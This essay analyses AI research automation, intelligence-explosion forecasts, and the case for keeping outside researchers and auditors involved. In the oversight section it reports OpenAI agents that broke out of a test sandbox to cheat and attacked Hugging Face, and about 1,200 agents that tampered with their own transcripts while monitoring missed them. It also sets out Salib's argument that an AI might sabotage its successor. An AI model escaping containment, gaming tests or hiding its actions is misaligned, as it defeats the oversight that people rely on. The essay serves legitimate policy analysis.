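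The square root is an assumption, and the published estimates of how well labour substitutes for computing power are too poor to confirm it. If labour and experiments were useful only in fixed proportions, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests, more labour alone would not have produced a doubling. The acceleration METR measured is some evidence against that estimate, unless AI has helped mainly by reducing the computing power each experiment needs or by improving the choice of experiments.

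Self-reports deserve caution. In March 2026, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams estimated their output with Mythos Preview, and the median answer was 4 times what it would have been without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the claim is very unlikely to be literally true, because it would mean the company would be just as well off with no AI and staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants said AI had made them 3 times faster but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic had stronger models by the autumn, so the later figure of 12 could be closer to the truth than the 4 was. But when METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it found that a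 staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because people are bad at answering such questions.

### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, written for Interconnects early in 2026, Nathan Lambert describes a process in which AI improves AI but much of the gain is lost. Lambert, who criticised the hidden limits on Fable 5, accepts that models are becoming central to their own development. But he denies that the loop will keep amplifying itself without losing efficiency, and he expects progress to be more linear than exponential.

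Lambert's main reason is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's error on a test set, but that doesn't guarantee that people will find the model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together while tracking many measures. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially when a gain in one place mustn't cause a loss in another. He recalls that a technique for automatically designing models attracted immense enthusiasm during his doctorate but never changed his job. He thinks researchers still rely on "intuition and managing complexity".

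Lambert also doubts that adding more agents will keep helping much. A researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents, and some can use 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think up 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Agents built on similar models also tend to propose similar solutions, which is a reason not to count millions of running copies as millions of researchers. Company politics over computing power adds a further delay, which Lambert expects to be permanent but small.

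At Anthropic, code per engineer rose more than 45-fold, effective labour rose perhaps tenfold by Cotra's estimate, and progress doubled. The periods don't match exactly, and scarce computing power explains some of the gap, but most of the extra code evidently didn't turn into extra progress.

The doubling is harder to reconcile with Lambert's view. Anthropic still moved at twice its former speed despite losses on that scale, and METR saw no sign of anything slowing it down. He can answer that METR measured well-specified tasks, the kind he expected AI to improve. That's fair, but it also means we can't tell from the assessment whether he is right about the rest.

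The usual reply to Lambert is that models' judgement will improve as their other skills did. Anthropic points out that models once failed to explain why a joke is funny or to solve linguistic riddles, and then learned. The improvement on the 129 research moments and the rise from 65% to 82% in Epoch's tests support this reply, but the November rerun of *TASTE* does not.

Much may depend on whether anyone can score research judgement well enough to train it. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that AI reviewers reliably rejected the agents' two papers, both of them weak, and suggested that a trustworthy reviewer of this kind could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. But a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as reliable, and nobody has yet shown that these reviewers would recognise a good paper. Judgement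 may well turn out to be learnable, but it would be rash to dismiss the researchers who have it before then.

### What is left to people

There is no single figure for the human share, because it depends on what one counts.

| What one counts | Share left to people |
|---|---|
| Lines of code at Anthropic, September 2026 | under 10% |
| Research and development that Claude did not lead, August 2026 | 74% |
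| Researchers' former working time, if AI makes them 4 times faster | at most 25% |
| Researchers' former working time, if AI makes them 10 times faster | at most 10% |

The last two rows follow from Amdahl's law. If a project that used to take 100 days of a person's time now takes 10, the part that still needs the person takes at most 10 days.

Even the lower figures are too high to support the argument that human researchers are irrelevant. In Tadepalli's model, with 1,000 people, AI equivalent to 99,000 more and the same elasticity as before, losing half of the people reduces research capacity by about 10% if 5% of the work needs them. The loss is about 24% if the human share is 10%, and about half if it is 74%, although 74% is surely too high, since people may lead work that Claude could have led. Forecasts of full automation may come true within a few years, but these numbers apply to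 the researchers whom a policy would exclude today.

Anthropic's data are about its own employees, who have unreleased models, enormous computing power and colleagues who know the methods. If their judgement is still essential, Anthropic shouldn't dismiss them, but that doesn't show that a university scientist without those advantages adds much to a frontier model. None of these studies traced how many of a developer's improvements began with published work by outsiders, which would be needed to judge how much outsiders contribute.

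A defender of exclusion could even use Lambert's account. He expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of "the best few researchers", and a few people could all work for the same company. But nobody can reliably pick them in advance. Researchers acquire judgement by doing research, often at universities, and a developer that relies on a few senior people will need successors if automation takes longer than it hopes.

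The shadow evaluations provide the best direct evidence about outsiders. The people who set the questions and graded the answers worked at the University of Toronto and the UK AI Security Institute, not at a frontier developer, and they had made progress where the agents had not. However, Kirgis and colleagues could not run their experiments on Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Their results therefore apply to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and they are still trying to get access to the stronger models.

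## What uncertain dates do to the case for exclusion

People still do essential work in AI research, but in two years they might not. Anyone who wants to exclude them now on the grounds that they will soon be unnecessary is relying on a forecast, and should know how good that forecast is and what happens if it is wrong.

### What forecasters expect

In *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), written in May, Jack Clark gave about a 60% chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor unaided by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance by the end of 2027. He thinks most AI progress comes from researchers scaling up a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that AI can already do much of this engineering. He didn't expect full automation sooner because some progress needs unusual ideas, which models had not yet produced in any major way.

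Clark also wrote that if no such model existed by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current approach to AI had some fundamental deficiency and that "it'll require human invention to move things forward". In that case, the field would need the people an exclusion policy would have removed.

OpenAI's target for March 2028 is an automated researcher under human supervision, so people would still be needed if the company met it. OpenAI has also said that rapid self-improvement isn't "necessarily an outcome we should pursue", according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

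Researchers are divided. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them, held in August and September 2025. According to a later summary, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), 12 of the 21 who addressed the question expected existing trends to continue until AI could match the labour of human researchers. Yet 16 of the 25 at some point doubted that the gains would be self-reinforcing. Their most common reason was that AI still needs a breakthrough, for instance in memory, creativity or taste.

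Academics were more sceptical than researchers at frontier developers. The interviewees attributed this partly to who chooses to work at AI companies and what they see there, and partly to the companies' incentive to exaggerate. The numbers don't measure opinion in the field, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those 25 came through the interviewers' contacts or other participants' recommendations.

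The biggest recent revision came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates barely moved in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August. Then, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

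METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled changed their minds more than anything else. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026. Their simple extrapolations now give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they restricted the model to match METR's figures, it gave a median of February 2027.

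The revision therefore depends heavily on one estimate. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic, which redacted much of the evidence, was about to list on the stock market.

AI counts as a superhuman researcher roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep its AI than employ the world's best researchers with no AI. But that company could still do better with both, so people may still have something to add even if the forecast for 2027 is right.

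Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who worked on the shadow evaluations of AI agents, expects people to remain a bottleneck after AI has automated every task that anyone can specify. They would do the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks. He also thinks this bottleneck is needed to keep AI under control.

### The record of past forecasts

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they had predicted within six months generally took six to 18 months.

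Todd's own forecast was far too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, although nobody had formally validated the result when he wrote.

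Ajeya Cotra made a similar mistake over a much shorter period. In January 2026 she guessed that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March, a new model was already estimated to do the same at tasks of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative.

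Some forecasts have been close, though, while others predicted faster progress than occurred. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025; the actual score was 40.7%. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. Lambert (2026) writes in *Where I stand on RSI* that the main dangers people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when predicted.

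This record is a good reason to take early dates seriously, but it is a weaker guide to when people will become dispensable, because most of the successful forecasts of fast progress concerned benchmark scores and revenue. Nobody has yet been able to check a forecast of when a developer can do without its researchers. That would depend on research judgement, which is one of AI's weakest skills so far.

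Forecasts of full automation have also changed widely within about a year. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* suggested that full automation before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough that departed from the existing trend. Fifteen months later, the AI Futures Project arrived at a forecast of 2027 by extending the trend. The next change could move the date earlier or later, and a policy that takes a decade to undo shouldn't depend on the latest forecast.

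### Why the loop might stall or never start

Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion is possible but describe several things that could prevent it. Good ideas get harder to find, and researchers working in parallel may duplicate one another's efforts. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as frontier models grow, better software alone can't produce an explosion. Developers can buy more chips, but improving or making chips takes years of manufacturing and construction, and power grids may not keep up.

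Data could run short too, because text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Models can partly make up for this by learning from their own attempts wherever a computer can check the result, which works better for code than for biology.

If each generation needed a three-month training run, there could be at most four generations a year, however fast the AI researchers worked. Developers might avoid this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but nobody knows how much a model can improve this way.

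Estimates of the loop's strength differ widely. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If his threshold is the same as $r = 1$ in Chan and colleagues' model, this puts $r$ between 0.1 and 0.2, whereas their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Both calculations use limited data. Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration, but he wrote in September, before METR published its estimate. He admits he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

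The cause of a stall would affect how much people mattered afterwards. If chips or electricity ran short, people would matter mainly for choosing which experiments to run. If the current methods stopped producing better models, as Clark considers possible, the shortage would be of new ideas, which might come from almost anyone with the right training.

People might also decide not to let AI improve itself without them. OpenAI wrote in September, in a passage Narayanan quotes, that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that developers should not pursue it until they can do so safely. A developer that followed this rule would still need people even if it had the technology to replace them.

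### Why an AI system might not build its successor

The law professor Peter Salib proposes a stranger obstacle in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024). He starts from the standard argument that advanced AI threatens people because a very capable system could have almost any goal, most goals give it reason to protect itself and acquire resources, and aligning it is hard. Salib argues that an AI system would face the same threat from a more capable successor. He uses words like "fear" as shorthand, and his argument requires only that the system behave as if it had reasons.

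Suppose a system, AI1, is trying to make as many paper clips as possible and gets credit only for those it makes itself. It builds a more capable system, AI2, and copies its goal into it, so AI2 gets credit only for the paper clips that AI2 makes. The two systems now compete for resources, and AI2 does best by eliminating AI1.

Whether an AI system would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognise the danger, and align a successor. It would go ahead if it could improve itself before it could recognise the danger, or if it had already solved alignment. Salib expects systems of roughly human ability to hold back, since people can see the danger but have not solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will pause near human level, "at least if AIs have their way". He also thinks AI systems could cooperate more easily than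 people to avoid an arms race among themselves.

That condition is the argument's weak point because it isn't currently met. Developers decide whether to train a new model, and Claude already does much of the work on its successors when Anthropic's staff ask it to. For Salib's obstacle to stop the loop, a system would need lasting goals of its own and the ability to refuse or sabotage the work. Developers would then need people again, but they would also have an AI system that resisted their instructions. The argument is a reason to be a little less confident that the loop will run once it becomes possible, but it doesn't support any particular date.

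### A decision with uncertain dates

Let $p$ be the probability that people become dispensable to AI research within two years. Let $G$ be the safety gained by excluding them now if that happens, and $L$ the loss from excluding them now if it doesn't. Exclusion pays on average only if

$$pG > (1-p)L \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{G}{L} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

If $p$ is 30%, the right-hand side is 0.7 divided by 0.3. The safety gain must therefore be more than 2.33 times the loss.

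| Chance that people become dispensable within two years | Exclusion pays if the gain exceeds the loss multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.00 |
| 30% | 2.33 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.11 |

Clark gave a 60% chance that a model could train its successor by the end of 2028, which is two years from December 2026. Someone who used that figure directly as $p$ would favour exclusion even if the gain were only 70% of the loss. But people might still improve on what such a model did alone. If there is an even chance of that, $p$ falls to 30%.

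The size of $G$ matters at least as much as the date. $G$ depends on how dangerous the excluded people are. For a university scientist without a large computing cluster, it may be close to zero. If $G$ is zero, exclusion isn't worthwhile at any probability.

This example leaves out a lot. Excluding people while they are still needed could prevent a leak, which would reduce $L$. Once AI has taken over the research, exclusion could still remove someone who would have noticed a fault, which would reduce $G$. $L$ and $G$ are both unknown, and even a small chance of preventing or causing an irreversible disaster could outweigh everything else. The example also assumes that exclusion is all or nothing and that someone must decide now.

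It may be better to wait until it is clear whether people are dispensable, and exclude them only if they are. Suppose $p$ is 30%, $G$ is 3 and $L$ is 1. Excluding people now is worth $0.3 \times 3 - 0.7 \times 1$, or 0.2, on average. Waiting is worth $0.9f$, where $f$ is the fraction of the safety gain it preserves, so waiting is better if $f$ is above about 22%. If $p$ is 60% instead, $f$ has to be above about 78%.

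To exclude people at the right time, a government would have to know how far AI research has been automated. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that policymakers can't reliably tell and depend too much on what companies volunteer, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*. They might wait too long, or exclude people after a false alarm.

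### What can be undone

Delaying a restriction reduces its safety benefit much more for some forms of participation than for others. If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can withdraw access within hours by closing an account or changing a filter. Governments can act quickly too. Field notes that the US government temporarily suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026. Waiting to restrict this kind of access loses little of the safety benefit, as long as nobody does serious damage in the meantime.

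Rebuilding a research community takes much longer. A doctorate usually takes four to six years. If universities stopped training AI researchers in January 2027 and started again two years later, after the loop had stalled, a student who then began a five-year degree would finish in 2034. The two-year mistake would leave a seven-year gap in the supply of new researchers. Experienced researchers could return sooner, but some would have found other careers, and the rest would have to catch up on two years of new methods.

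Independent expertise is at least as hard to replace. Outside evaluators learn what to look for by examining successive generations of models, and they build working relationships with developers as they do so. Chan and colleagues say that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish. A government that let outside evaluation lapse because it expected recursive self-improvement soon could not restore it in a few weeks if that expectation proved wrong.

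Anyone worried about the spread of dangerous methods can use this argument to reach the opposite conclusion. A developer can't take back a published training method or delete every copy of a model whose weights people have downloaded. Theft is just as permanent, and Lifland and colleagues warn that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China would probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

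Secrecy could also be worth more later than it is now. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. If progress sped up tenfold, that gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. A method that rivals would soon discover anyway might then give its owner a very large lead.

This is a strong reason to be careful about publishing methods that could help to bring about recursive self-improvement, because restricting them after publication would preserve almost none of the safety gain. It is a much weaker reason to stop scientists from using a model through an account that its developer can close, or to refuse to fund a doctoral student's study of AI. Showing a secret method to an outside reviewer falls in between, because the developer can end the reviewer's access and enforce a confidentiality agreement, but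 the reviewer will still know the method.

### Taking part before the loop closes

If the loop is likely to close soon, people have less time to affect what comes after it. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare in advance and might lose the opportunity to act once the explosion began. Axios reports that Anthropic has asked how to hold a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, to test the decisions of developers' leaders, their boards and governments. Such a drill is useful only if it happens beforehand and includes the people who would make the decisions.

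A calculation in Clark's essay shows why early work could matter so much. If an alignment technique is 99.9% accurate each time one model builds the next, its accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. If somebody improves the technique to 99.99% before the loop starts, it is still about 95% accurate after 500 generations. The calculation assumes that errors accumulate at a steady rate and that nothing corrects them, which may well be wrong. But if faults do build up this way, one researcher's improvement before the loop starts could be worth more than a great deal of later work.

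Outsiders may also lose their chance even if nobody sets out to exclude them. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected developers to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only four expected public release. The most common reasons for expecting internal use were that release would help competitors and that developers would rather use scarce computing power for their own research. A university group that can use a leading model today may not be able to in 2028.

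Field argues that very little will be lost if people prepare for self-improvement and it never arrives, while failing to prepare "could cost us everything". By preparing, he means public hearings, government measurement of AI capabilities and research into verifying treaties. The same reasoning wouldn't justify excluding researchers as a precaution, because a lot would be lost if they were excluded and self-improvement never arrived.

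One reply is that if the loop closes in 2027, there is no time to bring anyone in. New researchers need training, experienced ones need months to learn how a developer works, and teaching them takes staff away from other work. On this view, the people already inside should spend the remaining time on safety.

That is a reasonable objection to a large recruitment drive inside a frontier developer, but a poor argument for excluding people who already have the skills. An academic testing a model this month needs no new training, and a legislator can vote on a safety requirement without learning to build a model. METR's examination of Anthropic took eleven weeks. There is time for three reviews of that length between early December 2026 and the end of July 2027, and there would be time for one even if the February date were right.

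## Why outside oversight could matter when AI does the research

People who add nothing to the research can still change its outcome by finding an error, telling others about it, or giving a board or a government grounds to stop. METR's staff did nothing to make Claude more capable, but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), their report on Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts earlier and prompted wider concern about how close the top companies are to recursive self-improvement.

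Someone other than a reviewer may be the one who notices a problem. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's own models had carried out the attack after breaking out of the isolated system in which OpenAI was testing them, in order to cheat on the test. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Chan and colleagues describe roughly 1,200 agents that coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. OpenAI published its own reports, but Chan and colleagues could also draw on an investigation by people at METR and Redwood Research.

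### What one more reviewer adds

If research labour simply adds up, one person working beside AI worth 99,999 researchers supplies 0.001% of the total. Finding faults follows a different rule because the chances of missing a fault multiply. If each of $n$ reviewers independently catches a flaw with probability $d$, the probability that all of them miss it is

$$(1-d)^n$$

With $d$ at 20%, one reviewer misses the flaw 80% of the time and ten reviewers all miss it about 11% of the time.

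A reviewer who independently catches a fraction $d$ of flaws reduces the number of missed flaws by that fraction, regardless of how many other reviewers there are or how good they are. If an AI reviewer catches 95% of flaws, adding a person who independently catches 20% lowers the share missed from 5% to 4%. That person might be useless as a researcher and still prevent a fifth of the remaining failures. The gain in percentage points shrinks as the other reviewers improve, but a single point may matter a great deal if a failure could be irreversible.

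The weak part of this calculation is the word "independently". Reviewers with the same training, employer or software tend to miss the same things. Suppose half of all flaws are invisible to anyone who relies on a certain AI tool, and each reviewer who uses it catches 40% of the rest. Each of them still catches 20% overall, but the probability that ten of them miss a flaw is now

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6^{10} \approx 50\%$$

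An eleventh reviewer with the same tool reduces the share of flaws missed by about a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who works without the tool and independently catches 20% of all flaws reduces it to 40%.

This is an argument for outsiders in particular, since a developer's staff share an employer, tools and habits. The employer may also keep a finding private, in which case it hardly matters how many colleagues noticed the problem. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* gives a related reason for using outside assessors, calling them "additional protections against self-confirmation". But outsiders lose some of their advantage if they all use the same AI models to read a developer's records. Alan Chan told reporters in September that the AI tools investigators had used to review the Hugging Face agents' records were "super, super unreliable".

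More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each of ten reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of sound models, and any objection blocks a release, they will block 40% of sound models. This is the unilateralist's curse again, except that one mistaken reviewer can stop a release rather than cause one. Mistakes do less harm when reviewers can only report faults, because someone else can check the report, and confirming a fault is usually easier than finding it. But a report has no effect if nobody acts on it. If a developer ignored half of all warnings at random, each reviewer's 20% chance of catching a flaw would in effect be 10%, and ten reviewers would let 35% of flaws through.

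### Why rules triggered by release come too late

Reviewers also have to see the system in time. Many AI rules apply when a company puts a model on the market, but a developer can use a model for research months before releasing it, or without ever releasing it.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace the problem to product law, which is based on the assumptions that development ends before use begins and that the danger comes from use by customers. Neither assumption fits a system that does AI research. It may launch training runs and rewrite code that other systems depend on while its only users are still employees. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which are meant to comply with any request. The system may also change from week to week, because no customers need a stable version.

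When a public model has problems, users may complain and academics may publish findings, but outsiders see few such signs when a model is used only inside a company. This makes it hard for regulators to know what to investigate, because they can often get the information they need only by investigating.

Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules that governments had adopted or legislators had proposed in 2025. The table shows the rules as they stood in January 2026.

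| Rules | Coverage of internal use | What regulators learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably covered, except for systems built and used only for scientific research | Detailed reports once a model is on the market; serious incidents at any stage |
| California's SB 53 | Covered, but the law does not define key terms such as "extensively" | Quarterly summaries; incidents within 15 days |
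| New York's RAISE Act | Covered, with the same undefined terms | Quarterly summaries; incidents within 72 hours |
| Proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | No enforcement unless a developer releases the system | Code, data and weights on request, if regulators know whom to ask |

Both state laws mention internal use, but Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either for independently verifying what a company reports. The European exemption for scientific research could also become a problem if a developer argued that an automated AI researcher does only scientific research. Quarterly reporting is also slow for this technology. If AI progress reached ten times today's pace, each quarter would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now.

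Testing a model once, before release or before internal use, can also miss problems that appear only when the model is in use. In July, OpenAI restored limited internal access to a model built for long tasks after pausing its use over safety failures. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that monitored use inside the company had revealed behaviour that OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI found this problem itself, so outsiders are not the only ones who can find faults. But it did so by monitoring the model's internal use, which outsiders cannot do if they first get access on the release date.

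The published tests may not cover the systems that companies use internally. Chan said that models inside the companies often run without the safeguards on the public versions, and that developers' published evaluations may not have been representative of how staff use the models.

### What Chan and colleagues recommend

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* has 22 authors, including the well-known AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic. Their first recommendation is that governments find out more about how far developers have automated their research. In September 2026, they still judged that mandatory reporting either didn't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or didn't specify what companies should measure.

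They suggest that companies give standard reports to governments and outside auditors. To judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely, officials would need to know what limits the pace of research and how a company divides its spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. To notice one starting, they would need to know what share of research contributions AI makes and how fast AI is improving. To judge the risk of losing control, they would need to know how the company decides to expand internal use of its AI, which important research decisions involve AI, who or what monitors the systems, and what has gone wrong so far.

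METR collected some of this information at Anthropic, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks before publication, so the public can't use it for the first purpose. Confidential reporting to a government or an auditor would avoid most of the conflict with the danger argument. An official can learn that AI makes 60% of a company's research contributions without learning how to train a model.

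Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluation of these systems before internal deployment, and placing outside auditors within some companies. They cite as precedents the US bodies that inspect nuclear plants and supervise national banks. The stronger requirements would apply mainly to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or above some threshold, so a university group with a few processors would probably face none of them.

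Because visibility is useful only if somebody can respond to what it reveals, they also want governments to prepare ways of slowing automated research. These could include limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, or an agreed procedure for pausing particular work in a data centre. Some evaluations might have to run on networks with no outside connection. Countries could share incident reports, rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games and fund research into verifying agreements.

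They acknowledge that such powers have drawbacks. Delay would hold back medical and other benefits, and a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favours. Three of them list OpenAI or Anthropic as an affiliation. Their support is more notable because both companies would probably have to follow these rules, though their recommendations don't bind either company.

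### When people approve what they don't understand

All of this assumes that people can understand what they see, and Conitzer gives the best reason to doubt that. He imagines a self-improvement process in which people must approve each step, gradually stop understanding the steps, and keep approving them because the AI argues that they are safe. He compares these people to a judge deciding whether to grant bail to someone whom an opaque AI system has labelled "high-risk", and doubts that the judge would ever overrule the label. Judges know bail hearings well and the labelling system is fairly simple, so people would probably find it much harder to resist a superhuman AI that says an even more capable one is safe.

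Reviewers who usually defer to the AI add little, however many there are. If a reviewer who would catch 20% of flaws alone accepts the AI's verdict nine times out of ten, the catch rate falls to 2%. Ten such reviewers together still miss 82% of flaws. That may be worse than having no reviewers, because their signatures make the system look safe.

OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that people at the company were losing "the ability and the will" to take true ownership of research done by models, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield, quotes him and proposes testing whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it, and stopping the work if they don't.

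The auditors would work inside the company and follow its research as it happened. They would choose some contributions to examine at random and others because they saw signs of carelessness. A contribution might be a new training recipe, or an experiment and the conclusions drawn from it. After studying the code and results, they would call in the people responsible at short notice, so that nobody had time to cram. The meeting would last perhaps 90 minutes and resemble the oral defence of a thesis. Staff could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions.

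To pass, the team must adequately answer every question about the design, implementation and process, though only one member needs to know each answer. The standard for the findings and their analysis is lower, and the team needn't explain why the model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do that. The team fails if it has even one critical gap in knowledge. A failure halts any release that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team corrects the problem. The team can appeal, but the halt stays in force during the appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything.

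For the bail judge, this would mean explaining the evidence without looking at the label. A judge who couldn't would not be allowed to decide. The audit therefore makes people's failure to understand superhuman work a reason to stop, though it doesn't make them understand it. Bodkin and colleagues also cite experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked a machine's advice more carefully. If that holds in AI companies, the prospect of an audit would help even in the many cases that no auditor examines.

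Auditors could find widespread problems without examining everything, because each additional random audit lowers the chance of missing them. If 25% of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits would find at least one failure 99% of the time. If 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits. These figures assume that failures are independent. Random audits are much less useful for finding rare problems. If AI had sabotaged a single experiment among 10,000 contributions, 17 random audits would include it less than 0.2% of the time.

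No company has yet run a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot in which failure would have no binding consequences. They did measure review in open-source AI projects, by comparing code changes from early 2024 with those up to June 2026. The typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate on changes with no detected use of AI, and to 36% on changes with detected use.

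They read this as a sign of declining attention. Reviewers may also be working as hard as before but unable to keep up, since the same number of comments spread over 2.83 times as much code would give about 35% of the old rate. The share of changes that another person formally reviewed stayed near 80% where there was no sign of AI use. It was much lower for accounts that submitted changes in bulk, falling under 30% by the end. Review at frontier developers may be stronger or weaker than in open-source projects.

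The proposed audit doesn't cover what worries Conitzer most. A team wouldn't have to explain the model's behaviour, so it could pass by explaining its training code perfectly and still have no idea whether the resulting model would deceive them. The audit would show when people had stopped following the research, which is already a serious problem, but detecting deception would require other tests. Competition could also weaken the audits, and an auditor who depends on the company for money or access has a reason to pass it. Bodkin and colleagues think mandatory audits by someone the company didn't choose would be the strongest protection.

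Conitzer thinks that being in the loop is essential to good judgement, partly because leading models have recently failed in new ways that he isn't sure anyone clearly foresaw. People have to be involved to notice the next new kind of failure. If self-improvement eventually produced an AI whose reasoning no person could follow, the case for human reviewers would be much weaker. That would be a reason to give reviewers the power to stop the process earlier, while they can still follow it.

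### What outside evaluators could see in 2026

Outsiders often see too little for anyone to know how much they could contribute. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

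A government can also block another government's testers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the safety of AI models, has typically tested leading models before their release. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that this was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

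A senior US official explained the decision to withhold the models from British testers by saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), adds that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Neither reason concerns the testers' competence or whether they had anything to add. The second is a kind of argument from danger, but it would justify a delay, not a permanent exclusion.

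Outsiders could not tell whether US tests would be a substitute, because the White House had not published the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it finalised in August, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that American developers may again give the institute early access. The interruption was short, but a request was apparently enough to cause it, so an evaluator whose access depends on goodwill can lose that access just when a new model arrives.

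OpenAI's programme for outside assessors shows how much access can vary. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems, after Anthropic said it would set up a similar programme. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce.

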